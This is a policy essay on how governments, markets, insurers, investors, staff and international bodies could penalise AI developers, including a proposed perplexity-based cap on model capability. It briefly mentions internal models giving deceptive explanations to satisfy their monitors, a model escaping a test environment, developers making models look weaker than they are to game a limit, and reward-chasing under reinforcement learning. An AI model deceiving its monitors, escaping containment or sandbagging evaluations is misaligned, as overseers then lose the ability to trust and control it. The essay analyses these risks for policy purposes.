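The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer pledge, has no legal penalty either. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of oversight for advanced AI but relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

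The American government has shown that it will withhold contracts. In March 2026 SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, reported that Trump had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted military use of its models. OpenAI got a deal within hours. Anthropic lost the work rather than accept the terms, and by November it was able to sell $81 billion of shares to the public.

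The government could easily carry out the blacklisting because a rival was ready to take the contract. For the same reason, a government could refuse to buy from any developer without a current safety report and lose little. But in this case the government used its buying power against a developer that wanted to keep restrictions on its models, which shows that a credible enforcer can still push conduct in the wrong direction.

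### Access to the market

In June 2026 the White House put stronger pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI. A government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government, and Mythos came back on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress".

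This is the clearest recent case of a penalty that changed what leading developers did. They had a great deal to lose, they complied, and the government partly lifted the restriction in return. But the phrase "significant progress" gives other developers little idea of what they would have to do to get a model back. A penalty gives a better incentive if the conditions for ending it are public.

It also drew political criticism from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who argued publicly that restricting the most advanced American models endangered the country's position in the AI race. A later administration, or the same one in an election year, might be unwilling to face such criticism. The European Union has comparable legal powers that depend less on one president's willingness to act, but it has not yet used them.

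Customers can press developers to loosen safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September, Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers complained that the models refused too many requests. The regulator's penalty has to outweigh that pressure as well as the cost of the safeguards.

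### Chips, cloud computing and insurance

Computing power is the hardest thing on the list to replace, because training a leading model requires a huge supply of advanced chips, and few companies make them or rent them out.

The main example of withholding chips is American policy towards China. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there without a licence, and in July it signalled that it would allow sales again. Chinese developers have meanwhile relied partly on smuggled chips and on what they can learn from American models, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. These controls target a country, so no Chinese developer can end them by publishing a better safety report. They show that a state can restrict the supply of chips, but not whether the threat of doing so would make a developer keep a promise.

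Cloud companies are unlikely to penalize an AI developer by cutting off its computing power unless they have to. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the companies they part own. Suppliers can also see how much computing power a customer uses more easily than what the customer does with it. A law could require them to cut off unlicensed developers, but they would still have difficulty seeing what their customers were doing.

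Insurers have a direct interest in avoiding bad risks, but a developer with enough capital can insure itself. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers were reluctant to give OpenAI and Anthropic full cover against multibillion-dollar claims, and that the two developers were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. The threat of refusing cover would be stronger if a law made outside insurance compulsory, because insurers could then demand test results before agreeing to a policy. Even so, an insurer that will pay at most $300 million would lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to treat them differently.

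### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, told investors in its October prospectus that it had chosen to delay training a new base model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company could check this, but accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

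American law lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue the company over a materially false statement in the offering documents, without having to prove that it lied on purpose. An investor who pays $80 for a share in the offering and sells it for $70 after the falsehood comes to light can claim up to $10, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Across hundreds of millions of shares, that adds up to far more than $1 million. For later statements, such as a blog post about safety, investors generally have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

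This makes lying in some self-reports much riskier, but the law is protecting investors. If a false safety claim doesn't affect the share price, they have no loss to recover, however much the claim misleads the public. Companies can also often stay silent where no rule requires disclosure, so fear of lawsuits may lead them to shorten a safety report instead of improving it.

When a developer is publicly listed, researchers can also look for reputational losses in its daily share price. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Six days later, they rose about 7% on the morning that the training delay made headlines.

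Neither move is good evidence. On the day of the rise, an index provider was adding Anthropic to several stock indexes, which forced some funds to buy its shares. Chance is also hard to rule out with one company and a few days of data. If a newly listed share typically moves by 4% a day, a single announcement has to move it by roughly 8% to stand out from the noise. A researcher could get better evidence by comparing Anthropic's shares with other technology shares on the days of many such announcements.

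### Staff who can leave

Employees can see tests and decisions that regulators and shareholders can't, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. Axios' *AI+* (February 2026) reported that some experts at leading developers were quitting in protest or going public with their concerns.

The report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had disclosed a training delay in October, before the report appeared, so the delay should not be credited to the staff, although Dario Amodei, its chief executive, publicised it the week after the report.

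Losing recruits may also put pressure on developers, though less publicly. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

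Unlike most other penalties, resignation can cost the company the people most likely to notice and report the next breach, if the most cautious researchers are the ones who leave. Staff may therefore have more effect by staying, provided they can safely speak to a regulator.

### Models that never reach the market

A ban on selling a model doesn't penalize a company that doesn't sell it. In August 2026 Anthropic described a system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

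By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from customers misusing those models, but a model could still escape a test environment, and the company could still use it to build a stronger successor. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Withholding market access could still work if the penalty applied to the developer's other products. A regulator could suspend sales of an existing model until the company stopped using an untested one internally. This would hurt the company because it needs sales to pay for computing. The regulator would need legal authority over internal use and a way to find out about it.

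In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would let the government block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the proposal also includes outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

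Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of that wait, with exemptions for work on safety and security. According to techtrenches.dev, no outsider is known to check it. Anthropic did let METR, the testing organisation, spend 11 weeks inside the company between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator that relied on invited visitors would have the same problem, because the company could decide what they published and whether to invite them back.

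The credibility of a legal penalty depends partly on what triggers it. In October a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress allowed only the Commerce Department to seek to halt a model. The department would have had to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Halting a model is a severe penalty, but this trigger is so demanding that a developer could expect never to face it.

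### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national law applies to only some developers, and governments may hesitate to burden their own companies when foreign rivals don't face the same rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to pressure the governments themselves.

A new body, the International AI Organization, would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries. If a country let its developers skip safety tests, for example, it would fail its next audit. Its software companies would then lose foreign customers, which would give them a reason to lobby for a stricter regulator.

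The standards could require a licence to train any model with more than a set amount of computation (10<sup>24</sup> operations in the original example). Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Because a company would have to give its regulator information before training began, these rules would cover models it never meant to sell.

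Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying a country only if it writes the trade bans into its own law. Treaty members usually have to muster the political will to punish each violation. Under this plan, punishment would be automatic, and governments would need political will to stop it.

The proposal copies aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each country's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. Neither agency has to impose penalties itself. The Financial Action Task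 Force's grey list is a third model.

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures show that certification systems can last and spread. They are much weaker evidence that certification caused the improvement, since aircraft and navigation also improved greatly, and countries have passed money laundering laws that nobody enforces.

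Trager and colleagues raise most of the serious objections to this plan themselves. Software is harder to stop at a border than a ship because it can be downloaded. Powerful states have conflicting interests in AI and might use inspections to steal rivals' secrets. The plan therefore leaves each government to inspect its own companies, which requires other countries to trust that government. If one large market left, others might follow until the ban had little effect. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

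The hardest problem is who would act against the United States. The aviation system works partly because other countries need access to the US market. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, so it would sometimes be the target. Countries that refused American AI would give up many of the best models. Withholding certification looks like a credible penalty against a small country that tries to attract developers with lax rules, but much less so against the United States or China.

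### A common limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

Their colleague Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit.

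Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A recent model that produced major mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

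Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it reflects only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks and can greatly increase its abilities without changing the loss.

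IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

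A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

Kaplan's other main objection is that loss is easy to game. Companies normally want a model to look good on a test, but under this limit they would want it to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary design choices.

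Even honest loss figures aren't comparable yet. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39, but if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, its average loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per character would largely remove this problem. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, which rivals can't test their models on.

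#### Who would measure, and who would punish?

The OpenAI proposals leave these questions open. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki's post doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The Altman and Brockman post sets no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

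Outside testers could do the measuring. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily, but its auditors would also have to read each developer's training code and data and look for hidden abilities. Kaplan would add tests of finished models and of whether a model can evade monitoring, as well as auditors based inside the companies. A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, but it can also miss models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less.

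Under the proposal, a developer that broke the limit would suffer only damage to its reputation, while the gain from breaking it would grow the longer the limit lasted. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during that time, and a company that broke the limit could use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work, but they also want a limit on the methods.

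The other developers also lack a good way to punish a breach. If one crosses the limit, the obvious response is for its rivals to cross it too, which destroys what the limit was meant to protect. Hathaway and Shapiro found the same problem in wildlife treaties. The developers would need someone else to withhold something, most plausibly a government with power over market access or computing. Without one, the proposal is only a public promise to keep to a numerical limit, though the number would at least make a breach easier to see than with most of the promises made in Seoul.

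### Would developers leave or hide?

Opponents of heavier penalties predict that developers will move to more lenient countries or fall behind rivals that don't face the same rules. Developers can leave a voluntary pledge, and some could withhold products from a small market. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a company would have to move its researchers and data centres and would still want American customers.

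The worry about rivals is mostly about China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Restricting American computing power, by contrast, would shrink the lead. These estimates are for a future policy and depend on how much Chinese developers learn from released models, but they weaken the claim that any American restraint would give China the lead.

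The second prediction is that penalties will make developers hide their failures. This objection is stronger because so much happens inside the companies. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a developer will report an incident only if the consequences of reporting are milder than the penalty it can expect for hiding it. A heavier penalty for hiding would help, and so would raising the chance of discovery through whistleblower protection and resident auditors. So many employees spoke to Axios that a company probably can't count on keeping a serious incident secret.

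Neither remedy helps if the developer doesn't know the truth. The same employees described internal models that gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. A company misled by its models could file a false safety report in good faith, so a penalty for lying would not apply. A regulator could instead penalise a developer for failing to run agreed tests. This would give the developer a reason to look harder, but only for problems the tests can find.
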